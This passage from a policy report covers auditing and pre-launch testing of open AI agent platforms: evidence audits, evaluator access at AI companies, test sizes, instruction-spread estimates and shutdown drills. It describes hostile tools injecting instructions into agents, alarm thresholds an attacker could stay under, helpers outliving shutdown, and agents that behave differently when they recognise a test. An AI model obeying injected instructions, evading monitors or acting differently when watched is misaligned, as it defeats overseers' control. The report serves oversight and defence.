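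The reply also covers more agents than it first seems to. If the 50 developers had advertised their agents for any task, the Commission's draft guidelines would treat all 50 types as high-risk, and the duties to examine interaction would apply from December 2027. However, the developers could avoid this by clearly excluding the listed uses, and doing so would not make two pricing agents compete.

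If the reply is right, it resolves some of the uncertain EU answers about examining interaction. It is persuasive for the hostile tool, because developers already know that agents follow instructions hidden in tools. It is fairly persuasive for the overloaded website, because a developer that hosts its model can see how many agents use it. It is weakest for high prices, because a provider may assess them and then reasonably classify them as a commercial matter. Because the duties fall on the developers of models and agents, they would not require the platform's operator to check the registry, even though the operator could have removed the converter's description within the first hour.

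## What an audit of an open agent platform must cover

The operator of the invented platform could have stopped the hostile currency converter early only if its staff could detect changes to the tool and had a tested way to block it. A *pre-deployment audit* is an independent examination against stated criteria, finished before outsiders can use the system. It can establish whether the staff are ready to detect such changes and block the tool.

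The platform is hard to audit because most of the agents that will use it don't exist yet, or nobody knows about them. Suppose 20 invited developers connect 200 agents to a trial version. If the platform later grows to 10,000 agents, the auditor will have seen at most 2% of them, and probably not the worst ones.

An auditor of an open agent platform can't know which agents will join, just as a fire inspector doesn't know who will attend a concert. The inspector checks the hall's exits and alarms and sets a maximum number of people. The auditor can likewise examine the platform's entry rules, the permissions agents receive and the infrastructure they share, and test these with a sample population of agents. The audit's conclusion should also have limits. For example, it might hold for up to 10,000 agents that can each spend €200 a day, and lapse if the operator raises either number.

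### Seven things to examine

The operator holds most of the evidence, but not all of it:

| Item | Evidence the auditor needs | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | Records that link each agent to an owner; results of attempts to register under several names | Operator, any company that checks identities for it |
| Admission of agents and tools | Entry rules, past decisions, the history of each tool's code and description | Operator, toolmakers |
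| Limits on action and spending | The code that enforces the limits; records of refused requests | Operator, payment company |
| Message and action logs | Sample records that trace an action back to its source | Operator, owners, model developers |
| Detection | Alarm rules, missed and false alarms in trials, staff rotas | Operator |
| Isolation and shutdown | Timed trials of suspending an agent, an owner, a type or a tool | Operator, cloud company |
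| Incident handling | A written plan, the record of a drill, current contact details | Operator, toolmakers, payment company |

A description of an identity check is weak evidence that the check works, so the auditor should try to defeat it. The auditor could imitate the badly rated shop owner by registering 97 agents with different email addresses but the same payment card. If the platform treats them as 97 customers, it will probably accept their reviews too.

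The auditor has to check what happens to tools after approval, because the currency converter may have been harmless when the operator admitted it. A simple test is to change one sentence in an approved tool's description and see whether agents receive the new text before anyone has reviewed it. Some tools run on their makers' own servers, where the code can change without any change in the registry, so an audit of that code may be out of date the next morning. For these tools, the operator has to limit what the output can lead to, for instance by requiring the owner's approval for payments to new recipients.

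Spending limits have to be in the platform's software, because a hostile message may override limits that are only in an agent's instructions. Even a limit in software can fail when many agents act at once, and a test with one agent would not reveal this. Suppose an owner with a limit of €1,000 a day has spent €900, and ten of the owner's agents each ask to spend €100 at the same moment. If the software approves all ten requests before it records any of them, the owner will have spent €1,900.

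A useful log records the agent, its owner, the versions of the model and tools, and what the agent had read before it acted. To test the log, the auditor can plant a harmless phrase in a tool's output, let it pass through five agents and ask the operator's staff to trace it to its source. Part of the trail may be on an owner's computer or with a model developer, and the operator can't count on getting it unless its terms of service or contracts require them to provide it. Privacy is a better reason than storage space for deleting logs early. Storage space is rarely a good reason, because a million entries a day at two kilobytes each come to 360 gigabytes in 180 days, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

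Detection depends on people as well as software. If the alarms produce 300 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the operator needs 50 hours of review a day, or about seven full-time reviewers. The auditor should ask which of the hypothetical operator's 40 staff do this work.

The auditor should also time a shutdown, preferably at night. If one agent obeys a hostile instruction and the number doing so doubles every hour, it reaches 16 after four hours and passes 1,000 after ten. The test should include blocking one tool for every agent, because suspending agents one at a time would be too slow. The auditor also needs to know what happens to interrupted tasks and whether a suspended agent's passwords still work on other services.

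For incident handling, a drill is better evidence than a plan. The auditor could send the operator's staff a fake report that card details are leaking and record how long they take to reach the toolmaker, the payment company and the affected owners. In the EU, the staff would also have to recognise when the 72-hour deadline for reporting leaked personal data applies.

### What each kind of access can establish

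Documents are the easiest evidence to gather. A reader can notice, for example, that a plan calls for suspending any agent within five minutes but assigns nobody to work at night. A reader may also find that the evidence doesn't support a company's conclusion. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, made that judgment in May about part of an Anthropic risk report, after also reviewing some non-public material, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

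But a review of documents depends on what the company chose to write. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". A company may also express more confidence in public than it does internally. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company called a higher figure plausible.

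Outside testing can show whether a platform matches its documentation. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports tests of Agentverse, an open agent platform with more than 36,000 registered agents. The platform's documentation listed about 204 endpoints, which are addresses where software can send a particular kind of request. Only 29 worked fully with the standard credentials. Another 15 needed further authentication or parameters, and many of the rest returned errors because they were not yet available or no longer in use.

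In early 2026, Dey and Viradecha found that Agentverse kept logs only for a recent period and had no way to search them, so tracing a hostile message back through several agents would have been difficult. The platform also stored secrets, such as passwords, by account rather than by agent, so one compromised agent might expose the secrets of its owner's other agents. Dey and Viradecha note that the platform is changing quickly.

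An outside tester sees what the platform does for one user at one time, but not who responds to an alarm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about models. Tests of a finished model miss harm during the company's earlier use of it, as in the Hugging Face attack. They also miss faults in the company's procedures, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Agents on a platform might also behave better when they notice the auditor.

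With access to code and logs, an auditor can find out why a control worked and where it won't. Suppose the operator's policy limits payments to €1,000, and the platform rejects an outside tester's payment of €1,001. The code might reveal that the limit doesn't apply to payments through an older interface, and the logs would show whether anyone had used that interface during the trial. The audit also needs live trials, because code and logs can't show how strangers' agents will behave together.

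### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies agreed in autumn 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside them. Both arrangements cover models and their developers rather than agent platforms, but their terms show what a platform auditor would have to negotiate.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". The six-person team uses company equipment and has access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance, but it decides what falls within those categories.

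Redactions can leave the public with an audit's conclusion but little of its evidence. Between August 12 and October 29, METR used unreleased models' test scores, internal training metrics and conversations with researchers to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose where the redactions mattered and disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

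OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the assessors' access depends on the task and can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.

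The agreements restrict what these assessors can do and publish:

- Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
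- OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

Many researchers thought this fell well short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

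The restriction on what employees say would probably harm a platform audit most. A night-shift moderator may be the only person who knows that staff routinely ignore an alarm, and an operator has little reason to confirm it. Redactions are easier to justify. If the public report revealed that an alarm sounds at 1,000 identical messages, an attacker would send 999 to avoid setting it off. The public doesn't need that number as long as a regulator gets the full report.

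### The Digital Services Act's yearly audit

Article 37 of the DSA already requires very large platforms and search engines to pay at least once a year for an independent audit of their compliance, including their systemic risk assessments. They must give the auditor access to their data and premises and answer questions.

The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is simply positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to explain how it will make them or why it won't. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential information and details that would weaken security, but the European Commission and the national regulator receive the complete version with reasons for each removal. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, by contrast, the complete version goes only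 to a body connected with OpenAI.

Platforms published the first of these audits in late 2024, and large accounting firms carried out most of them. Critics objected that the platforms had chosen and paid their own auditors. The Act doesn't define a good risk assessment, so auditors often relied on benchmarks from the companies they audited. Critics also complained that the reports dealt more with whether a procedure existed than with whether it reduced harm. These auditors had no earlier audits to follow, so some of the faults may disappear with practice.

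The lack of benchmarks would be a bigger problem for agent platforms. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. She argues that the companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control.

Her objection is strongest for broad claims. An auditor would struggle to check a rule that an operator must "adequately manage risks from interaction", but could much more easily check a rule that staff must be able to block any tool for all agents within 15 minutes, at any hour. Legislators could start with rules like the second and add more ambitious criteria as audit methods improve.

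Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act begin only after the European Commission has designated a service as very large. An agent platform would instead need its first audit before it opens, and another after any major change, such as adding payments.

### Who pays the auditor

The DSA has rules to protect auditors' independence. An auditor may not have provided other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit, and must promise not to provide any in the year after. The fee can't depend on the result, and nobody may audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years. Even so, an auditor that earns €300,000 a year from a client could lose up to €3 million in fees if it offends the client early on. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a fund to which all operators contribute.

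Nonprofit evaluators avoid some of the problem. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it free access to models. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space.

Social ties and dependence on a company for access can also influence auditors. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, partly because METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The rules for accountants would treat some such ties as conflicts of interest. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic agrees that evaluators need independence and should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate, but a ban on equity wouldn't address social ties or revocable access.

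The possibility of being acquired by the company it assesses can also create a conflict of interest for an evaluator. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but another evaluator might hope for such an offer. OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

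The objection about authority matters most for a platform audit. Disclosure and cooling-off periods can reduce auditors' personal conflicts of interest, but only a law can give an auditor access that the operator can't withdraw because it dislikes a question.

### When the auditor makes a mistake

An audit may also miss a serious fault. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company, while PIP was making breast implants from industrial silicone. In *Schmitt* (2017), a case about these implants, the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to inspect devices or make unannounced visits, but had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French appeals courts later held TÜV Rheinland liable to some of the women who had received the implants.

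The case suggests that a law on platform audits should specify what the auditor must test. An auditor required only to read the operator's documents might not be liable for failing to discover that a shutdown switch never worked.

However, unlimited liability could drive auditors away. If one audit in 100 misses a fault that causes €40 million in damage, the average cost is €400,000 per audit, more than the €300,000 fee in the earlier example. German law caps accountants' liability for ordinary negligence, with higher caps for larger clients. A similar cap for platform auditors, combined with compulsory insurance, would still give them a reason to be careful.

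Insurers that have to pay for a platform's failures have good reason to want a strict auditor, and they could also put pressure on operators. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes mandatory tests before deployment and insurance premiums that depend on how persistently and independently an agent pursues its goals. The method is untested and measures single agents, so the premiums would not reflect the risk of collusion.

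### Too few auditors

Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, which is two person-years of work. If a platform audit took as much work, auditing 100 platforms a year would require 200 full-time specialists. The annual audits in Illinois and the work of the outside auditors promised under the White House accord will also need many of the same people.

The shortage is one of expertise as well as numbers. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said in October that reviewers need expertise in the particular systems they assess and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She also warned that testing a complete agent remains expensive. An open platform adds the cost of testing many agents together.

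Common standards would help with such audits. METR has contributed to one, AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. The standard makes it easier to see how freely an evaluator could work, but an operator would still need separate criteria for things like an acceptable shutdown time.

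Dividing the work would probably help sooner. Ordinary security auditors already know how to examine identity checks, payment limits, logs and incident plans, so the few people who understand how agents interact could concentrate on hostile tools, detection and the live trials.

### Open-source software without an operator

Two owners who run OpenClaw on their own computers can connect their agents without a hosted platform. The public source code would give an auditor an easy start. But no one decides who may join, holds all the logs, or can suspend an agent for everybody.

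The auditor would have to examine a release of the software instead, checking, among other things, whether a new installation accepts messages from strangers, whether it prompts the owner before a first payment and how it verifies updates. The publisher holds this evidence and its record of fixing reported flaws. Default settings deserve the most attention, since many owners never change them.

The audit's result would apply only to the version audited, as published. An audit of an earlier version would be a poor guide to OpenClaw 2.0, for example. Owners can also alter their copies. The foundation reported 4.5 million new agents each week in July. If 1% of them ran with weaker security settings, the audit would not cover 45,000 new agents a week. Owners can check their own copies against a digital fingerprint of the audited code, but the fingerprint gives strangers less assurance, because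 an altered copy can send them the original's fingerprint.

It is also unclear who should pay. A nonprofit foundation could pay with donations, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not allow authorities to fine open-source stewards, and a strict audit duty might persuade volunteers to stop publishing. It would make more sense to place the duty on companies that sell products based on the code, as Microsoft does with Scout, and on the services that many agents share.

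ClawHub's operator, for instance, could show an auditor how it reviews skills, and a payment company could show how it limits spending. If two agents negotiate by email and pay through that company, its spending limit would apply. But nobody would check their messages for signs of fraud, and each owner could shut down only their own agent.

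## Testing an open agent platform before launch

An operator that controls its platform can fill it with test agents before outsiders join. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which Reid and colleagues followed up in their report, recommends moving from simulations to a sealed-off copy of the system, then a small pilot, and finally a monitored launch. Most faults should then appear while they can do little damage.

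Assume that the developers of all 50 agent types on the invented platform supply copies of their agents for testing, and that each of the platform's 10,000 agents will start 20 exchanges a day with other agents.

### Single agents and pairs

The auditor first runs each agent type alone against a fixed script, with its real tools and instructions. Each type goes through 20 situations, 30 times each, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. That makes 30,000 runs for the 50 types. Some runs should use slightly reworded instructions. *Risk Analysis Techniques* warns that a new prompt or an extra tool in effect creates a different agent.

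Testing agents individually catches an agent that gives card details to anyone who asks. Boddy and Joseph compare mandatory tests of this kind to crash tests for cars. Like a crash test, which reveals little about traffic, a test of a single agent reveals little about how agents interact.

The auditor next tests the agents in pairs. There are 1,225 pairs of different types and 50 pairs of identical agents, for a total of 1,275, so 30 runs per pair requires 38,250 runs. The identical pairs matter because two copies may make the same mistake or settle on the same high price. Pair tests can reveal the pricing problem if each run lasts long enough for both agents to learn how the other responds. They can't reveal problems that require a third agent, such as one agent approving a payment because two others have already agreed to it.

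Thirty clean runs are weaker evidence than they seem. If a pair fails with probability p in each run, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce 30 clean runs 5% of the time is:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the pair fails less than about 10% of the time. A pair that fails an average of once in 20 runs would pass the whole test 21% of the time.

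For low failure rates, dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same bound. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs per pair, or 38 million for all the pairs. That target is reasonable because the platform will have 200,000 exchanges a day, and one failure in 10,000 would mean 20 failures a day.

If all 38,250 runs are clean, the combined results put the average failure rate across pairs below about 1 in 12,750, but one bad pair could still fail far more often. It therefore makes sense to run more tests on pairs that will meet often or handle money. A thousand clean runs for each of the 20 riskiest pairs would put an upper limit of 0.3% on each pair's failure rate.

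### Mixed groups

Fifty types form 22,100 triples, counting those that repeat a type, so running each triple 30 times would take 663,000 runs. Testing random groups is a way to look for problems with fewer runs. With 500 random groups of ten different types, about 95% of the 19,600 triples of different types would appear together at least once.

Most triples of agents would appear together in only a few runs, so this method finds common failures but misses rare ones. The auditor must also work out which of the ten agents caused a failure, perhaps by repeating the run and leaving out a different agent each time. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately adding faults, such as late replies, missing agents and contradictory tool results, to see whether the group recovers or makes things worse.

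Testing agents in small groups can also hide differences between them. In the simulated markets that Bansal and colleagues built, the performance gaps between models widened as the markets became more complex.

### A simulated population

A larger simulation can reveal slow changes, such as rising prices, and sudden ones, such as a rush to one electricity supplier. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a useful way to build one. They ran three simulated second-hand markets, each with 100 agents, for 30 simulated days. They then copied each market's final state, put the model being tested in control of 20 of the agents, and ran each copy for another seven days. The 20 agents had ordinary instructions in some copies, sales deadlines in others, and orders to cheat in the rest. Because copies of the same market started with the same goods and histories, a difference between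 them probably came from the change being tested.

All five tested models tried to promise the same item to several buyers, even under ordinary instructions. Deadlines raised the number of such attempts from 71 to 107. The effect of deadlines also depended on the rest of the population. They raised the share of the tested buyers' purchases affected by certain seller failures by about 10 percentage points in two of the markets but did not raise it in the third. In the original 30-day runs, new failures were still affecting completed deals and other final outcomes in the last ten days, so a simulation of a day or two could easily miss them.

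An auditor also needs better evidence than the platform's own sales figures. When Wang and colleagues told agents to cheat, the share of deals that the platform recorded as completed fell only from 86% to 83%. But the share of tested sellers' deals that were completed with an unavailable or overstated item rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. The simulator could detect this because it kept a separate record of who owned each item and what condition it was in.

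### How far to trust a simulation

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a simulated agent platform with the same platform after it opened. The closest evidence is about the simulated people that testers use to give agents tasks.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulators and found that the simulators inflated agents' success rates by making their work too easy. Simulated users also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people expressed dissatisfaction. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks, and narrowed it somewhat by combining simulators with complementary strengths.

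The error can go in either direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that, in retail tasks, tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated and real users also exposed different failures, which is more worrying for an audit than an error in the success rate.

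*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which is larger when the simulation is less realistic. With a factor of three, a simulated rate of 2% becomes 6%. The size of the factor is a judgement that the auditor should make before seeing the results. This method cannot account for failures that never occurred in the simulation, because their simulated rate is zero.

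### A hostile participant

The auditor should cause rare failures deliberately, because waiting for them to occur is slow. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested four models in 20 scenarios. The models took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases where they had to continue work in which another agent had already begun to do something harmful.

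An attacker or an error will probably start it. If one decision in a million goes wrong without any attacker, and each of the 10,000 agents makes 100 decisions a day, the chance of at least one bad decision on any given day is about 63%.

The test needs an attacking agent that will carry out attacks when instructed. When Wang and colleagues told seller agents to cheat, the share of deals completed with an unavailable or overstated item rose from 13.9% to 55.5% for GPT-5.4, but only from 13.1% to 16.2% for GPT-5.5. An auditor who used GPT-5.5 as the attacker could easily have concluded that the market was resistant to cheating. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the harmful work with a model modified to refuse less.

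The auditor should also check that test runs are isolated from one another. Wu and colleagues were able to pass information between two supposedly separate environments created by mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, because both were on the same default network. On a test platform, such a leak could contaminate other runs or let a planted instruction escape.

### Whether an instruction spreads

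The main result of the hostile test is the number of further agents that each affected agent affects. Epidemiologists call it the reproduction number, R. In the simplest version of the model that Wu and colleagues adapt to agents:

R = exchanges per day × chance of passing the instruction on × days until detection

With 20 exchanges a day, a 2% chance of transmission per exchange and three days until detection, R is 1.2, so each case leads to more than one new case on average and the number grows. The instruction dies out if staff detect and isolate each affected agent in less than two and a half days. If they do so after one day, R is 0.4.

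At R = 1.2, the formula used earlier for the random network with R = 3 gives a large outbreak of about 31% of the platform, or 3,100 agents. At R = 0.4, each initial case leads to about 1.7 cases in total, including itself, so an attacker who starts with 60 agents would still affect about 100.

A single trial proves little, because even when R is 1.2, an instruction planted in one agent dies out by chance about two times in three. Ten trials in which the instruction died out every time would be much better evidence, because with an R of 1.2 that would happen only about 2% of the time.

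The calculation assumes that:

- each exchange reaches a different agent that the instruction has not yet affected
- all agents are equally active and equally likely to pass the instruction on
- an affected agent keeps spreading the instruction until staff isolate it, and never catches it again
- the instruction travels only through exchanges on the platform

Real platforms will break some of these assumptions. Suppose 1,000 busy agents start 110 exchanges a day and the other 9,000 start 10, so the average is still 20. If agents also contact each busy agent 11 times as often as each of the others, the busy agents receive 55% of all exchanges, and the instruction reaches them first. The average newly affected agent then starts 65 exchanges a day, and R is 1.3 even with one-day detection. Limiting the busiest agents would help much more than slightly lowering everyone's limit.

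The 2% chance may be far too low for a deliberate attack. *AgentWorm* (2026) models the spread of an attack that succeeded 40% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. At 40%, an agent with 20 exchanges a day creates eight new cases a day, so staff would have three hours to isolate it. Instructions can also spread outside the platform. In simulations for *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants through documents that their users exchanged, without direct contact between the assistants.

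### The shutdown drill

The time until detection has to be measured in a drill, because the operator's own estimate is likely to be optimistic. Suppose the auditor plants 20 harmless marked instructions. Staff find 18 of them within six hours, but two are still spreading when the trial ends after 30 days. The median detection time is at most six hours, which would make R at most 0.1, but the mean is at least three days, which makes R at least 1.2. The mean is the right figure because the few instructions that nobody notices cause most of the spread.

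How a platform delivers its logs affects this time. On Agentverse, the live platform that Dey and Viradecha tested, monitoring software had to keep requesting the latest logs because the platform did not send them continuously.

Staff should then suspend every agent of one type, about 200 agents on average, and check an hour later what is still running. Some agents start helper agents, and Reid and colleagues warn that the helpers can continue unsupervised after the original agent stops. If each of the 200 agents has started three helpers, staff have to stop 800 agents, and a 99% success rate leaves eight running. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal on to helpers and giving each helper a time limit in case the signal fails.

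Staff who expect a drill will respond faster than usual, so the auditor should not announce the date. Even an unannounced drill on the platform can't show whether owners are running copies of the same agents elsewhere.

### A limited launch with caps

The test eventually has to include real owners and real money. Anthropic's *Project Deal* shows one way to limit the damage. In December 2025, 69 employees let agents trade their belongings for a week, with a budget of $100 each, according to NDTV. Once trading began, nobody could intervene. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and the employees exchanged goods based on only one. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

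The budgets limited the participants' total spending to $6,900. But even if all 186 deals had gone well, they would only have shown that the failure rate was likely below about 1.6%, and colleagues in one office are less likely to cheat one another than strangers are.

The invented platform could open with 500 agents that can each spend €20 a day. If staff detect a problem within a day, the agents can spend at most €10,000 before then. With 10,000 agents, a daily limit of €200 each and detection in three days, they could spend up to €6 million. Spending caps do not limit the harm from leaked data, so the operator should also keep sensitive accounts off the platform at first.

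Live use also provides evidence quickly. Five hundred agents with 20 exchanges a day produce 30,000 exchanges in three days, as many as the auditor needed to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 for a single pair. These exchanges are only a rough guide to the platform's average failure rate, because the same agents appear repeatedly and the operator may not recognise every failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques* notes that close supervision during a pilot can also hide problems that appear when fewer people are watching. An attacker could also wait to act until the operator raises the caps.

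### What the tests would cost

The estimates below assume an average price of €2 per million tokens and 8,000 tokens per model call. Costs rise or fall in proportion to either figure. The population rows use the earlier assumption that each agent on the platform processes 2 million tokens a day.

| Test | Size | Cost of running the models |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 30,000 runs of 25 calls | €12,000 |
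| Pairs | 38,250 runs of 50 calls | €30,600 |
| Mixed groups | 500 runs of 250 calls | €2,000 |
| Simulated population | 1,000 agents for 30 days | €120,000 |
| Hostile participant | Ten seven-day copies of that population | €280,000 |
| Total | | €444,600 |

The population tests account for 90% of the total cost, so the total depends heavily on how active the agents are. Agents in the simulated markets of Wang and colleagues made about nine calls per simulated day. At that rate, the last two tests would together cost about €14,400 instead of €400,000. But agents that make fewer calls also have fewer chances to develop problems, so the cheaper simulation would be less informative about a busy platform.

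Testing all 1,275 pairs 30,000 times each would cost €30.6 million, which no small operator could afford. People would also have to review some runs, mainly to check the model that judges the results. Reading 1% of the runs from the first three tests, at 20 minutes per run, would take about 230 hours.

### From results to a decision

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) points out that an evaluation describes how an agent behaved under test but does not fully settle whether a company should deploy it. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the operator decides this after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose limits that the platform already meets.

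A legislator or regulator could set criteria like these in advance:

| Criterion | Launch | Launch with caps | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, after applying the safety factor | Below 1 without caps | Below 1 only with caps | 1 or more even with caps |
| Blocking a tool for all agents within 15 minutes, at night | Staff succeed | Staff succeed | Staff fail |
| Largest possible spending before detection | Operator could compensate owners without caps | Operator could compensate them only with caps | Operator could not compensate them even with caps |
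| Serious failures in pairs or groups | None remain | They involve only types that the operator can keep out | They involve types that the operator cannot recognise |

The strictest test result determines whether the platform can launch and under what limits. Suppose the tests find a 2% chance that an agent passes an instruction on and a mean detection time of one day, so R is 0.4. A safety factor of three raises R to 1.2, and the platform can't launch without caps. If the operator limits agents to 10 exchanges a day, the adjusted R falls to 0.6. The platform could then launch with that cap if it also passed the other tests.

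High prices are harder to fit into such a table, because each shop's conduct may be legal and the operator loses nothing. One possible criterion is the price the agents settle on in a simulation. In the earlier example, where the shops pay €6 for each item, an auditor could compare the agents' price of €10 with the price reached by simple programs that always undercut each other. Lawmakers would still have to decide how large a gap is too large.

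### When to reopen the audit

A financial firm repeats its conformance tests after a material change, and an agent platform needs a similar rule. These changes should reopen the audit, though usually only part of it:

- **A new model.** If 17 of the 50 types run on the model that changes, 714 of the 1,275 pairs include at least one changed type. The auditor would have to repeat more than half of the pair tests, at a cost of about €17,000.
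- **A new payment tool.** It changes what a hostile instruction can achieve and how much money agents can lose. The auditor should repeat the hostile test and the shutdown drill.
- **A tenfold population.** If alerts rise from 300 to 3,000 a day, reviewing them takes 500 hours a day instead of 50. Should detection slip from one day to three as a result, R would rise from 0.4 to 1.2 without any change in the agents.
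- **A new agent type.** It forms 51 new pairs, counting itself, which take 1,530 runs and cost about €1,200.
- **Looser limits or entry rules, or a connection to another platform.** Each lets agents do things, or meet other agents, that the audit did not cover.
- **A serious incident that the tests did not predict.** The auditor should find out why before the operator raises any cap.

New types may arrive every week, so the operator could run the cheap pair tests itself and call the auditor back once enough has changed. If the number of types grew from 50 to 500, the number of pairs would grow from 1,275 to 125,250, and the auditor would need a different way to choose what to test.

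### How an audit can still fail

The agents invited to a test may differ from those that join later. Reid and colleagues suggest testing against a range of agents that strangers might plausibly bring, but they note that the results depend on the tester's assumptions about how those agents work. If the trial leaves out a kind of agent that makes up just 5% of the live platform, nearly 10% of random exchanges between two agents will involve at least one agent of that kind.

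Reid and colleagues also describe a check for agents that behave differently when they recognise a test. The tester gives an agent the same task several times but changes one statement, telling it that it is under evaluation, in real use or unmonitored. A difference in behaviour is a warning sign. Small differences take many runs to detect. The tester needs about 1,100 runs under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 2% to 4%. Finding no difference does not prove that the agent behaves well, because it may have recognised the test from something else, such as payments that never reach a real bank.

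Finally, the platform will change after launch, partly because of the agents on it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, it competes for the same scarce slots with dozens of other agents that have adapted their strategies.

An operator can detect some of this drift by repeating a fixed set of tests every month and comparing the results with those from before launch. With 20 exchanges a day and one-day detection, R rises from 0.4 to 1 if the chance of passing on a planted instruction rises from 2% to 5%. The operator should lower the caps and reopen the audit well before R reaches 1, even if nobody has announced a change to a model or a tool.
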